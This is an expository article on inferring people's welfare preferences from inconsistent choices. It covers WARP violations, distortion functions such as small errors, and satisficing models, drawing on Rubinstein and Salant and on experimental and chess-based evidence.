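# Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices by modelling the decision process

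## The problem: choices that no single preference explains

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. It dates to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, and welfare economics, which studies whether people are better or worse off, still relies on it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, reduce the textbook version to two premises: a person's choices reveal coherent preferences, and satisfying those preferences makes the person better off. Behavioural economists have collected a lot of evidence against the first premise. People choose differently when the options are worded differently, or switch from one option to another because a third, which they don't want, has been added. When choices conflict like this, we can't infer a person's welfare directly from them, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find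 no consensus on what to do instead.

Some economists think that a person who chooses inconsistently still has a single ranking of the options, but that some mental process affects how the ranking leads to a choice. The person may overlook some options, for example, or settle for the first one that is good enough. An economist who knew the process could work backwards from the inconsistent choices to the ranking.

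### From choices to a ranking

A person chooses among finitely many alternatives, such as jobs or routes to work. A menu is the set of alternatives available on one occasion. A choice function gives the one alternative the person would pick from each menu, including menus that may never come up. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses the example of a job-seeker, whose choice function gives the job she would take if every job in the world were open to her and the job she would take from any shorter list of offers. An ordering is a ranking without ties that is complete (it ranks every pair of alternatives) and transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z). The observer is whoever sees the person's choices and wants to judge the person's welfare from them.

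If an ordering does lie behind the choices, the observer can recover it by ranking first what the person picks from the full set, second what the person picks from the rest, and so on. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this ranking explains the choice from every menu if removing alternatives the person was not going to pick never changes the pick. Economists more often express the same requirement as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which says that if a person picks x from a menu that contains y, the person never picks y from a menu that contains x. If the observer sees the choice from every menu, a single ordering explains the choices exactly when WARP holds.

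Inferring from a person's choice of x over y that x is better for her takes assumptions that the choices themselves cannot confirm. Osborne and Rubinstein list three: she has a preference relation, she knows which alternatives are available whenever she chooses, and she takes the best of them. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives an example that violates the second assumption, in which someone uses a search engine and looks only at the first page of results. She picks the best item on that page, but the item she would have liked most is on the second. The standard inference would rank the item she took above the one she never saw. The three assumptions also don't restrict what a person prefers. Someone who always chose whatever hurt most would count as rational in this sense, so inferring welfare from preference requires a separate premise.

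Even consistent choices don't show that the assumptions are correct. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Osborne and Rubinstein show that an ordering can always explain such choices. In their example with four candidates, the employer ranks them d, c, a, b from best to worst, and only c and d are good enough. The ordering that fits the hiring decisions is c, d, b, a. An observer who took this to be the employer's ranking would get two of the six comparisons backwards, and checking the choices against WARP would not reveal the errors.

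### Two ways to violate WARP

When WARP fails, the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. The failures come in two kinds, which Manzini and Mariotti (2007) illustrate in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* with a driver who has three routes to work, A, B and C. Roadworks sometimes close one route, so the observer learns which route the driver takes from each pair as well as from all three. Suppose the driver takes A when all three are open. If the driver also takes A whenever only one other route is open, a single preference explains the choices, with A ranked first and the other two ranked by the choice between B and C.

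Now suppose the driver takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ordering can produce this pairwise cycle. WARP fails because the driver takes A over C when all three routes are open, but C over A when B is shut.

Or suppose the driver takes B over A and B over C when only two routes are open, but takes A when all three are. A preference that ranks B first explains the choices from pairs, but not the choice from all three. This is a menu effect, in which an alternative wins every pairwise choice in a menu but the person does not choose it from the full menu.

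With three alternatives there are 24 possible choice functions, because each of the eight patterns of choice from the pairs can be combined with any of the three choices from the full menu. Only six of the 24 fit a preference ordering. Of the other eighteen, six contain a cycle and twelve contain a menu effect.

Neither failure is a curiosity. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64 percent of subjects produced at least one cycle among just three alternatives. As for larger menus, Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment with cameras, in which about 1,300 people answered each question. Camera A had the better average rating and camera B had more megapixels, and 52 percent chose B. When the question also offered camera C, worse than B on both counts, B's share rose to 68 percent while C attracted 2 percent. If everyone obeyed WARP, adding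 C could only draw people towards C, so B's share could not have gone up. (The experimenters did not ask people to choose between A and C, so strictly the figures show violations of WARP without showing which kind.)

Most older experiments offered subjects only pairs of alternatives, so they could not have found a menu effect. In *Categorize Then Choose*, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) had subjects choose among sequences of payments over time, from every menu that four such sequences can form. A majority violated WARP, and menu effects accounted for most of the violations. Using every menu also gives much more information than using only pairs, since four alternatives allow 64 patterns of choice from pairs but more than 20,000 from all menus.

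Manzini and Mariotti prove that when the observer sees the choice from every pair and every triple, choices violate WARP if and only if they contain a pairwise cycle or a menu effect.

Start with a menu effect. The pairwise winner beats the alternative that the person actually picked when the two are alone, and loses to it in the larger menu, which violates WARP at once. Next take a cycle. However long it is, it contains a cycle of three, because the observer has a choice from every pair. Whatever the person picks from those three together, one of the other two beats it head to head, and WARP fails again. (This is why the triples matter. In a cycle seen only through pairs, no two alternatives ever meet twice, so there is nothing for WARP to forbid.)

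For the other direction, suppose WARP fails, so the person picks x from one menu and y from another, although both menus contain x and y. Suppose also that there are no cycles. Then every menu has exactly one pairwise winner, an alternative that beats each of the others when the person chooses between just the two. If x is not the pairwise winner in the first menu, choosing it there is a menu effect. If x is the winner, then it beats y, so y is not the pairwise winner in the second menu and choosing it there is a menu effect.

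The split is useful because a proposed explanation may account for one failure but not the other. Manzini and Mariotti show, for instance, that a person who eliminates alternatives by applying a fixed series of criteria can produce cycles but never a menu effect, however many criteria they use.

### Frames

Choices can also change while the menu stays the same. A voter may be more inclined to choose a candidate because their name is first on the ballot. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, use the term "frame" for such a circumstance, which affects the choice but, in the observer's judgement, not the chooser's welfare. The order of names doesn't affect how well the candidates would govern, so an observer who sees the voter choose differently when the order changes has reason to attribute the difference to the order.

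The observer can misjudge what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein mention a matchmaker who picks a different man depending on which woman he is to meet. The woman is not a frame, since each pairing is a different outcome. A similar mistake can make a sensible choice look like a violation of WARP. In an old example that Osborne and Rubinstein retell, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. The waiter comes back to say that there are also snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but switches to steak. No ordering of the four dishes explains this, but the diner has learned that the kitchen serves frog's legs and so probably knows how to cook a steak. If the observer counts good steak and doubtful steak as separate alternatives, the inconsistency disappears. The observer therefore has to decide what counts as the same alternative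 on two occasions before testing for consistency.

### Working backwards through a process

If the choices still conflict after the observer has made those decisions, the observer can try to recover preferences by modelling the decision process. Manzini and Mariotti began this line of work with their 2007 article. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, gave the method a general form, and in the same year Masatlioglu and colleagues applied similar reasoning to people who overlook some of their options. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, call it the model-based approach, to distinguish it from welfare criteria that assume no decision process.

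The observer assumes that the person has a welfare ordering, an unobserved complete and transitive ranking that reflects what is better for the person. The observer then conjectures a process that turns this ordering into choices. The candidate orderings are those that could have produced all the person's observed choices through that process. If there are none, the observer rejects the conjecture. If several conjectures survive, Rubinstein and Salant pool the candidates from all of them.

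Standard revealed preference is the simplest case of this method. The conjecture is that the person considers every available option and chooses the best. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) tests this conjecture, and if the choices from all menus satisfy it, exactly one preference explains them.

The driver with the pairwise cycle fails that test but may be following a different process, which Masatlioglu and colleagues study. In this process, the driver takes the best of the routes that come to mind, and closing a route that had not come to mind doesn't change which others do. The driver takes A when all three routes are open but switches to C when B is closed. If B had not come to mind, closing it would have changed nothing, so the driver must have considered B and preferred A to it. The choices don't show where C ranks. It may be the best route (C, A, B), in which case the driver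 forgot it both when all three were open and when only B and C were. It may be the worst (A, B, C), in which case the driver forgot A when only A and C were open. It may also lie between A and B (A, C, B).

The observer infers only the rankings that all the candidate orderings share. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe their version of this rule as "very conservative", and it is conservative in that the observer never chooses between orderings that fit equally well. The inferred rankings can still be wrong if the conjecture about the process is wrong.

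Manzini and Mariotti explain the same driver's cycle without any forgetting. Their driver first rules out any route that clearly has more traffic than another open route, and then takes the shortest of those left. B clearly has less traffic than C, the other traffic comparisons are too close to call, and C is the shortest route, followed by A and then B. This accounts for all of the driver's choices. If the second criterion is the one that reflects the driver's welfare, then C is better than A, which the observer could not tell from the same choices under the first explanation. One might well object that the driver cares about traffic too.

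Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abductive: it infers whatever would best explain the evidence, and the conclusion is only as good as the explanation. In *Introduction*, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) list among the approach's known problems that choices alone may not distinguish one process from another. Making the conjecture vaguer doesn't help, because it must exclude some patterns of choice to be useful. If the observer allows that the person might overlook anything at any time, then every choice fits every ordering, because the person may have noticed no other option. Rubinstein and Salant hold that meaningful conclusions about welfare require assumptions about how preferences turn into behaviour. They also assume that a welfare ordering exists, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

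## Distortion functions: from a welfare ordering to the orderings a person displays

Suppose a voter ranks three parties, the Left (L), the Centre (C) and the Right (R), in two surveys. From best to worst, the ranking is L-C-R in one survey and C-R-L in the other. Rubinstein and Salant use this example to show how an observer can derive a single ranking from two conflicting ones by making an assumption about the voter's mistakes. They arrive at C-L-R, which the voter gave in neither survey.

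### The framework

Rubinstein and Salant call the observer's evidence a behavioural data set. It is a set of orderings the person has displayed, each in some circumstance that counts as a frame. The observer can collect orderings by asking people to rank things, as in the surveys, or by watching what they choose. Watching takes more work because the observer has to see choices from enough menus in the same circumstance to work out an ordering. Those choices also have to satisfy WARP. The framework therefore suits people who are consistent within each circumstance but not across circumstances. It doesn't cover the driver with the pairwise cycle, whose choices conflict even though only the menu changes.

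A distortion function, D, expresses the observer's conjecture about the mental process. For each possible welfare ordering ≻, D(≻) is the set of orderings that someone with that welfare ordering might display. A welfare ordering is consistent with the data set Λ if every ordering the person displayed belongs to D(≻), that is, if Λ ⊆ D(≻). Welfare orderings that meet this condition are called candidate orderings. The person need not have displayed everything in D(≻), so a small data set can fit many welfare orderings.

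Perfect rationality is the case D(≻) = {≻}. The data then fit only if they contain a single ordering, which is the only candidate.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone whose choices minimise his own happiness, so that D(≻) contains only the reverse of ≻. As before, the data fit if and only if they contain a single ordering, but his welfare ordering must now be the reverse of that ordering. No behavioural data set could distinguish this distortion function from the previous one, so an observer needs some other reason to believe in one of them. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, suggest that this reason will usually come from evidence other than choices, such as people's eye movements or how they browse a website.

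### Small errors

The voter's case requires something between these extremes. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that the person sees the alternatives as roughly evenly spaced on a scale of value. When ranking them, they may overrate or underrate any alternative, but by less than the distance between neighbours.

Suppose the three parties are worth 30, 20 and 10 points to the voter, and every error is smaller than 10 points. If the voter underrates the best party by six points and overrates the middle one by six, the voter ranks the middle party above the best. The voter can't rank the worst party above the best, because the two errors would have to add up to at least 20 points.

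In general, if x ≻ y ≻ z, then x stays above z in every ordering the person displays, so only neighbours can swap. An alternative can't take part in two swaps at once. If y swapped with both x and z, the person would display z above y and y above x, and so z above x, which errors this small cannot produce. D(≻) therefore consists of ≻ itself and every ordering that results from swapping one or more non-overlapping pairs of neighbours.

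In these orderings, no alternative moves more than one place. *Fibonacci, Motzkin, Schroder, Fuss-Catalan and other Combinatorial Structures* (2019) includes them among the structures counted by the Fibonacci numbers. There are three such orderings for three alternatives, five for four, and eight for five. For ten alternatives there are 89, out of more than 3.6 million possible orderings.

With three parties it is easy to check every welfare ordering by hand:

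| Welfare ordering | Orderings the voter might display | Includes L-C-R? | Includes C-R-L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-C-R | L-C-R, C-L-R, L-R-C | yes | no |
| C-L-R | C-L-R, L-C-R, C-R-L | yes | yes |
| C-R-L | C-R-L, C-L-R, R-C-L | no | yes |
| R-C-L | R-C-L, C-R-L, R-L-C | no | yes |
| R-L-C | R-L-C, R-C-L, L-R-C | no | no |
| L-R-C | L-R-C, R-L-C, L-C-R | yes | no |

Only the ordering C-L-R could have led to both of the voter's answers. The voter swapped the Centre and the Left in one survey, and the Left and the Right in the other.

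The conclusion depends on the even spacing. If the voter thinks all three parties are about equally good, a slight misjudgement could turn C-L-R into R-L-C. The rankings contain no information about spacing, so the observer has to get it from another source or assume it. The observer also has to assume that the voter's welfare ordering was the same in both surveys. Someone who moved from the left to the centre-right between the surveys would give the same pair of answers, and the observer would attribute to them a view they may never have held.

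With three alternatives, the data could not easily have shown the conjecture to be wrong. If the voter gives two different orderings, the observer can reject small errors only when one is the exact reverse of the other. The test is stricter with four alternatives, because once the voter has displayed one ordering, 13 of the 23 others would refute the conjecture.

### The inferred relation

Checking every possible ordering soon becomes impractical as the number of alternatives grows. Rubinstein and Salant give a shortcut that uses only comparisons between alternatives the person ranked with another in between. They write a ≻<sub>E</sub> b if, in at least one displayed ordering, a is above some third alternative x and x is above b.

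In L-C-R the Centre lies between the Left and the Right, so L ≻<sub>E</sub> R. In C-R-L the Right lies between the Centre and the Left, so C ≻<sub>E</sub> L. Together these give C-L-R. The voter put the Left two places above the Right in one survey and the Right one place above the Left in the other, and only the one-place difference can be a mistake.

To see why this inference is safe, suppose that the person displays a above x above b, although b is really better than a. Then x must belong somewhere in the welfare ordering:

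- If x is really between b and a, the person could not have displayed a above b.
- If x is really above both, the order is x, b, a, and the person could not have displayed a above x.
- If x is really below both, the order is b, a, x, and the person could not have displayed x above b.

Every case is impossible, so a must be better than b. Every candidate ordering therefore agrees with all the inferred comparisons. If those comparisons form a cycle, no ordering can agree with them all, and the observer should reject small errors.

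Rubinstein and Salant prove that the converse also holds. If the inferred comparisons contain no cycle, the data are consistent with small errors, and the candidates are exactly the orderings that agree with every inferred comparison, however they rank the other pairs. To see why, suppose an ordering agreed with every inferred comparison but couldn't have produced one of the displayed orderings. It would have to rank some a above x and x above b where the person displayed b above a. Wherever x appeared in that display, it would create an inferred comparison that contradicts the supposed ordering. If x came first, for example, b would lie between x and a, which would imply that x is better than a, but the supposed ordering ranks a above x.

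The observer only has to check for cycles of two or three alternatives, because if there are none of these, there are no cycles at all. Suppose the shortest cycle has four or more alternatives, x₁ ≻<sub>E</sub> x₂ ≻<sub>E</sub> x₃ ≻<sub>E</sub> x₄ and so on back to x₁. Because x₁ ≻<sub>E</sub> x₂, some displayed ordering has an alternative x between x₁ and x₂. Let y be one of x₃ and x₄ that is not x. If y is above x in that ordering, then x lies between y and x₂, so y ≻<sub>E</sub> x₂, which closes a shorter cycle. If y is below x, then x lies between x₁ and y, so x₁ ≻<sub>E</sub> y, and the cycle can skip x₂. Both cases contradict the assumption that the cycle was the shortest. For ten alternatives, the observer needs to check 45 pairs and 120 triples instead of millions of orderings.

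A cycle of two arises when, for example, the voter displays both L-C-R and R-C-L, which make the Left both better and worse than the Right. A cycle of three appears if the voter also answers R-L-C in another survey, which adds R ≻<sub>E</sub> C to the earlier C ≻<sub>E</sub> L and L ≻<sub>E</sub> R. The three answers together are not compatible with small errors, although any two of them are.

### When there is only one candidate

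The voter's two answers were enough to determine the whole ranking. Rubinstein and Salant show that consistent data leave a single candidate if and only if every pair of alternatives, a and b, meets at least one of two conditions:

1. In some displayed ordering, a third alternative lies between a and b.
2. A third alternative lies above both a and b in one displayed ordering and below both in another.

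If another alternative lies between a and b, the inferred relation ranks them directly. The other condition ranks them by comparing each with a third alternative. The voter always put the Centre immediately above the Right, which isn't enough by itself to show that the Centre is better. But the Left was above both in L-C-R and below both in C-R-L. The observer can infer from the first ordering that the Left is better than the Right, and from the second that the Centre is better than the Left, so the Centre must be better than the Right.

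Often the answer is not unique. Suppose someone ranks four holiday destinations a-b-c-d every time. The inferred relation puts a above c and d, and b above d, but leaves the other three comparisons open. Five welfare orderings fit this relation: a-b-c-d, b-a-c-d, a-c-b-d, a-b-d-c and b-a-d-c. The observer can't tell whether a or b is the best destination, even though the person has never given a conflicting answer.

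If the person also displays b-a-d-c, the observer learns that b is better than c, so both a and b are better than both c and d, and four candidates remain. If the person then displays a-c-b-d, the observer can infer that a is better than b and c is better than d, which leaves only a-b-c-d. Mistakes help the observer in this model, because the observer learns something from a mistake that moves an alternative into or out of the gap between two others that a correct ranking can't reveal. Whatever the distortion function, a new displayed ordering can remove candidates but never add any.

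With only two alternatives, we can't use the small-errors model to infer the welfare ordering. The person might display either ordering whatever the true one is, and there is no third alternative to rank between the two alternatives.

### What a set of orderings leaves out

A set records which orderings the person has displayed, but not how often. A voter who answers L-C-R in 99 surveys and C-R-L in one gives the observer the same data set as a voter who gives each answer 50 times, so the observer concludes C-L-R for both. A single recording error could therefore change the conclusion, and one wrongly recorded R-C-L would refute the conjecture. Rubinstein and Salant mention an alternative in which the distortion function gives a probability to each ordering the person might display, so that the observer could look for the welfare ordering most likely to have produced the data.

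A set of orderings also doesn't show which circumstance led to which ordering. Omitting this information is reasonable when the observer doesn't know the circumstances, or knows them but has no theory of how each one affects people. If the observer has such a theory, Rubinstein and Salant pair each ordering with its frame and let the distortion depend on the frame.

### The likeness to voting

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking for a society. Rubinstein and Salant's problem is similar, but their rankings come from one person in many circumstances. Treating those rankings as a set is equivalent to ignoring who cast each vote and how many people voted the same way.

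Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory, shows that except in the very simplest cases, no procedure for combining people's rankings meets four conditions set by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists these conditions. The procedure should handle any rankings that people might have, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two alternatives based only on how people rank those two. There should also be no individual whose strict preferences it always follows.

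An observer who assumes small errors doesn't try to meet all of Arrow's conditions. The method can't handle every combination of rankings, because some data sets have no candidate welfare ordering. Its conclusion about two options can also depend on where the person ranks a third. From L-C-R and C-R-L, the observer infers that the Left is better than the Right. From C-L-R and R-C-L, the observer infers the opposite. In both data sets the person puts the Left above the Right once and below it once, and only the position of the Centre differs. Arrow would count this dependence as a fault, but here the position of the Centre is evidence of which ranking contains the mistake.

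If a person ranks a above b every time, the small-errors model may leave open which is better, as with the holiday destinations, but the observer never has to conclude that b is. If a candidate ordering ranks b above a, the two must be neighbours in it, because otherwise the person could never have displayed a above b. Swapping them gives another ordering that agrees with every inferred comparison, so it is also a candidate. This need not hold for other distortion functions. Rubinstein and Salant describe a process with larger mistakes under which a person who always ranks one alternative below another must really prefer it.

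These differences come from the assumption that there is a correct ranking to find. Some theories of voting share this assumption. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, traces these theories to the Marquis de Condorcet, who supposed in the eighteenth century that voters try to judge what is best for society and sometimes get it wrong. Condorcet argued that an alternative that wins a majority against every other is most likely to be best. Young finds that this isn't strictly true, but that Condorcet did propose a correct rule for finding the ranking of all the alternatives that is most likely to be right.

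Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, ask which familiar voting rules can be justified by assuming that votes are noisy perceptions of a correct outcome. This assumption justifies only some of the rules if voters make their errors independently, but it justifies every rule if the errors may depend on one another in any way. An observer of one person's choices faces the same danger if the conjecture is too vague.

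### Several conjectures at once

An observer who has more than one explanation for a person's conflicting rankings can test each distortion function separately and, as Rubinstein and Salant propose, pool the candidate welfare orderings from those that pass.

Suppose the observer thinks that the voter either makes small errors or sometimes misreads the scale and lists the parties from worst to best. Under the misreading conjecture, D(≻) contains ≻ and its reverse. If the voter answers L-C-R and C-R-L, the observer can rule out misreading, since neither ordering is the reverse of the other, and C-L-R is the only candidate, as before. If the voter answers L-C-R and R-C-L, the observer can rule out small errors, and those two orderings are the candidates. If the voter only ever answers L-C-R, both conjectures remain possible. The welfare ordering could then be L-C-R, C-L-R or L-R-C under small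 errors, and L-C-R or R-C-L under misreading. These four distinct orderings do not all agree on how to rank any two parties.

Pooling is therefore cautious, and it doesn't favour the simpler explanation. If a voter always answers L-C-R, perfect rationality would also explain the answers and would leave only that ordering. But the other two candidate orderings remain as long as the observer also allows for small errors. Pooling also doesn't combine the conjectures. A voter whose welfare ordering is L-C-R might answer C-L-R by a small error and R-C-L by misreading the scale. If this voter also answers L-C-R correctly, no single conjecture explains all three answers. The observer would have to write a new distortion function that allows both kinds of mistake.

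More data may not settle which conjecture is right, even if the observer knows the circumstances. Benkert and Netzer give an example with two alternatives and two frames. Under one conjecture, the person displays the true ordering in the first frame and the reverse in the second; under the other, it is the other way round. An observer who knew which conjecture was correct could recover the person's preference from a single observation, but one who considers both possible can see the person's behaviour in both frames and still not know which alternative the person prefers.

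## Satisficing: inferring preferences from good-enough choices

A satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first whose value exceeds a threshold, as when an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this procedure in 1955 as a more realistic account of choice than maximisation. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that people may satisfice when it is hard to work out an option's exact value but easy to tell whether it is good enough, or when looking at another option takes time.

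A satisficer also needs a rule for when no option is good enough. A person with perfect recall goes back and takes the best option, while a person with no recall takes the last one. For example, a recruiter who can call candidates back might choose the best of them, but one whose earlier candidates have found other jobs has to settle for the last candidate.

### Why a satisficer looks like a maximiser

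If the options always come in the same order and the threshold doesn't change, the person's choices obey WARP, so a single ordering explains them. That ordering puts all the satisfactory alternatives at the top, in the order the person comes to them, because the person takes the first satisfactory alternative on any menu that contains one.

The unsatisfactory alternatives rank below the satisfactory ones. With perfect recall, they stay in order of welfare, because the person chooses the best of them when nothing satisfactory is available. With no recall, they rank in reverse order of presentation, because the person then chooses whichever comes last.

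An observer who saw only these choices would have no reason to doubt that the person was maximising. But the person may be pickier on some days than on others, and different thresholds can produce different orderings. Rubinstein and Salant use these orderings as the behavioural data set.

### Perfect recall

The distortion function for perfect recall, D<sub>PR</sub>(≻), contains every ordering produced by taking a group of alternatives at the top of ≻, sorting that group by order of presentation, and leaving the rest in their original order. The group consists of the satisfactory alternatives and may be empty or include every alternative.

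For example, suppose the welfare ordering is c-a-b and the options come in alphabetical order. The person displays c-a-b if only c is good enough or nothing is, a-c-b if c and a are both good enough, and a-b-c if all three are. With ten alternatives, a satisficer of this kind can display at most ten orderings, whereas someone who makes small errors can display 89.

The observer doesn't know which alternatives were satisfactory, but can work out that some were not. Rubinstein and Salant define the upper tail of a displayed ordering as the longest run of alternatives, starting from the top, that follows the order of presentation. The lower tail is everything else. The satisfactory alternatives are all at the top and in order of presentation, so they are all in the upper tail, and anything in the lower tail was unsatisfactory.

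Suppose that b is in the lower tail and the person ranks a above it. If a was satisfactory, a is better than b because it passed a threshold that b failed. If a was not satisfactory either, the person chose the one they preferred, so a is again better. Rubinstein and Salant write this inference as a ≻<sub>PR</sub> b. The observer can't tell how two alternatives in the upper tail compare, since the person may have chosen one only because it came first.

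With three alternatives in alphabetical order, the observer can infer the following from each ordering:

| Displayed ordering | Upper tail | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | a, b, c | nothing |
| a-c-b | a, c | a and c are both better than b |
| b-a-c | b | b is better than a, and a is better than c |
| b-c-a | b, c | b and c are both better than a |
| c-a-b | c | c is better than a, and a is better than b |
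| c-b-a | c | c is better than b, and b is better than a |

Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a person who chooses from these alternatives on Mondays and Fridays. On Mondays the person takes c whenever it is available and otherwise a, which gives the ordering c-a-b. On Fridays the person takes a whenever it is available and otherwise c, which gives a-c-b. The two orderings conflict over a and c. But on Mondays the person passes over a to get to c, so a was not good enough and c must be better. On Fridays the person has a lower threshold and stops at a. The only candidate welfare ordering is therefore c-a-b.

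Perfect recall fits a data set if and only if no two inferred comparisons contradict each other. The candidate orderings are then all those that agree with every inferred comparison. The observer only needs to check pairs here, whereas under small errors the observer also had to check for cycles of three.

To see why, take two displayed orderings whose inferred comparisons don't conflict. The lower tail of one must contain the lower tail of the other. Otherwise, some alternative x would be only in the first lower tail and some alternative y only in the second. The observer would then infer from the first ordering that y is better than x, and from the second that x is better than y. The two orderings must also agree on how to rank the alternatives in both lower tails. So the ordering with the largest lower tail contains every comparison the observer can infer, and these comparisons can't form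 a cycle because they come from a single ordering.

This also means the observer learns the ranking from a single displayed ordering, the one from the day the person was pickiest. The other orderings can refute the conjecture but can't add to the ranking. In the example, an observer who saw only Mondays would reach the same conclusion, while one who saw only Fridays couldn't tell whether a or c was best.

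The candidates differ only in how they rank the alternatives in the smallest upper tail. If it contains three alternatives, there are six candidates. There is exactly one candidate when the smallest upper tail contains a single alternative. Rubinstein and Salant express this condition for a single candidate as a requirement that, in some displayed ordering, the alternative the person ranks first comes later in the presentation than the one the person ranks second.

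The test is fairly strict. Perfect recall is incompatible with eight of the 15 possible pairs of different orderings of three alternatives, while small errors are incompatible with only three. For example, if the person had displayed b-c-a on Fridays instead, the observer would have inferred that b is better than a, contradicting what happened on Mondays. But someone who always displays a-b-c can never fail the test, and the observer learns nothing about this person's welfare, because every alternative may have been good enough.

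### No recall

With no recall, the person's displayed ordering ranks the satisfactory alternatives in order of presentation, followed by the rest in reverse order of presentation. The distortion function D<sub>NR</sub>(≻) contains every ordering produced by dividing ≻ at some point and arranging the two parts in this way. The person's welfare now affects the displayed ordering only by determining which alternatives are satisfactory.

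Rubinstein and Salant call the alternative presented last Z. It is at the bottom of the satisfactory group if it is satisfactory and at the top of the unsatisfactory group if it isn't, so everything the person ranks above Z was good enough and everything below Z was not. The observer therefore infers that a is better than b, or a ≻<sub>NR</sub> b, if some displayed ordering places a above Z and Z above b.

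The data have to pass two tests. First, in every displayed ordering, the alternatives above Z must follow the order of presentation and those below Z must follow the reverse order. Second, the inferred comparisons must contain no cycle. If the data pass both tests, the candidates are again all the orderings that agree with these comparisons.

The choices on Mondays fail the first test. Since c comes last, it is Z, and the options ranked below it should be in reverse alphabetical order, with b above a. But the person ranks a above b. The person takes c from the full menu, so neither a nor b can be good enough. Someone with no recall would then take b from a menu of a and b, because b comes last, but this person takes a.

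The observer can never rank Z. A person who reaches Z without finding anything good enough takes it, either because it is good enough or because nothing is left. The choice is the same in both cases, so a candidate ordering remains a candidate wherever we move Z.

The employer in Osborne and Rubinstein's example has the true ranking d-c-a-b, but he has no recall, and his choices display the ranking c-d-b-a. An observer who knows the process correctly infers only that c is better than a and b. The choice between a and b reflects only who came last, so the observer can't tell which is better. If the employer later lowers his standards so that a passes too, his choices display a-c-d-b, and the observer can also infer that a is better than b. The observer can't infer anything about d, the best candidate, from these or any further observations.

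Some data sets fit both kinds of satisficing. Rubinstein and Salant show that the candidates under perfect recall are then always among the candidates under no recall. If the person in the earlier example made choices only on Fridays, perfect recall would leave a-c-b and c-a-b, and no recall would also leave a-b-c. An observer who doesn't know which kind of satisficer the person is, and so pools the candidates, can conclude no more than one who knows the person has no recall.

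### Do people satisfice?

It is difficult to tell from choices alone whether someone is satisficing. If the threshold and the order of presentation are both fixed, a satisficer's choices look like those of a maximiser. If the order can change from menu to menu in ways the observer doesn't see, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because every option might be good enough and the person might always take the first one they see. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore propose recording how a person's provisional choice changes while they are still thinking.

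Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, ran such an experiment with students at New York University. The students chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. The experimenters could assume that more money was better, but the students had to do arithmetic to find out which option was worth most. In the main experiment, 76 students faced 1,066 menus. They had two minutes for each and could change their selection as often as they liked. The option they had selected at a random moment counted as their choice. They learned which moment only afterwards, so it was in their interest to always keep the best option they had found so far selected.

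Someone who examines options one by one, and evaluates each correctly, should only ever switch to something worth more. The switches of 68 students fitted this pattern better than at least 95 percent of random simulations did. For these students, Caplin and colleagues estimated the threshold that best separated the values at which they stopped from those at which they kept looking:

| Number of options | Threshold, simple sums | Threshold, complex sums | Missed the best option, simple sums | Missed the best option, complex sums |
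|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 | 11% | 47% |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 | 26% | 59% |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 | 38% | 81% |

These thresholds accounted for about 86 percent of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and about 78 percent when they were complex, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Caplin and colleagues also considered two other explanations. Students who found a high value early stopped early, which does not fit the idea that they searched for a fixed time and then took the best option they had found. The other explanation is that they looked at every option but made arithmetic mistakes. The mistakes would have to be very large to explain the choices, and even then this model predicts that students would miss the best of 40 complex options 44 percent of the time, about half as often as they did. It also predicts that they would switch to worse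 options more often than they did.

Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, looked for satisficing outside the laboratory, among chess players. Computers have solved every endgame with up to six pieces, so researchers can tell whether a move wins, draws or loses under perfect play, independently of players' choices. The data cover about 227 million decisions by some 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. In each decision, the player had at least one winning move and at least one non-winning move. Players failed to choose a winning move about 6 percent of the time.

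The test relies on some moves being harder to evaluate than others. Suppose a player has several winning moves, and one of them becomes more complicated. A satisficer who considers it is more likely to decide, wrongly, that it isn't good enough and keep looking, so she plays the other winning moves more often. A maximiser plays them less often, because she picks the move with the highest estimate, and a move that is hard to judge is more likely to be badly overrated.

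Salant and Spenkuch measured complexity by how many moves it would take to force checkmate and by how many replies the opponent would have. They checked these measures in an experiment with nearly 4,000 players, who misjudged complicated moves more often. In the Lichess data, making one winning move more complicated led players to choose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. This held in slow games and when players had at most ten moves to choose from. Among the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions, the test rejected maximisation for more than 80 percent.

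Players might prefer to win quickly, in which case a move that leads to a longer game would be worse as well as more complicated. Salant and Spenkuch therefore also compared moves that were equally far from checkmate but left the opponent with different numbers of replies, and the result held.

It is harder to rule out that players overlook complicated moves. The test allows for maximisers who consider only some of their moves, but it assumes that a move's complexity doesn't affect whether they consider it. If players are less likely to notice complicated winning moves, they will favour simpler ones even if they choose the best move they notice.

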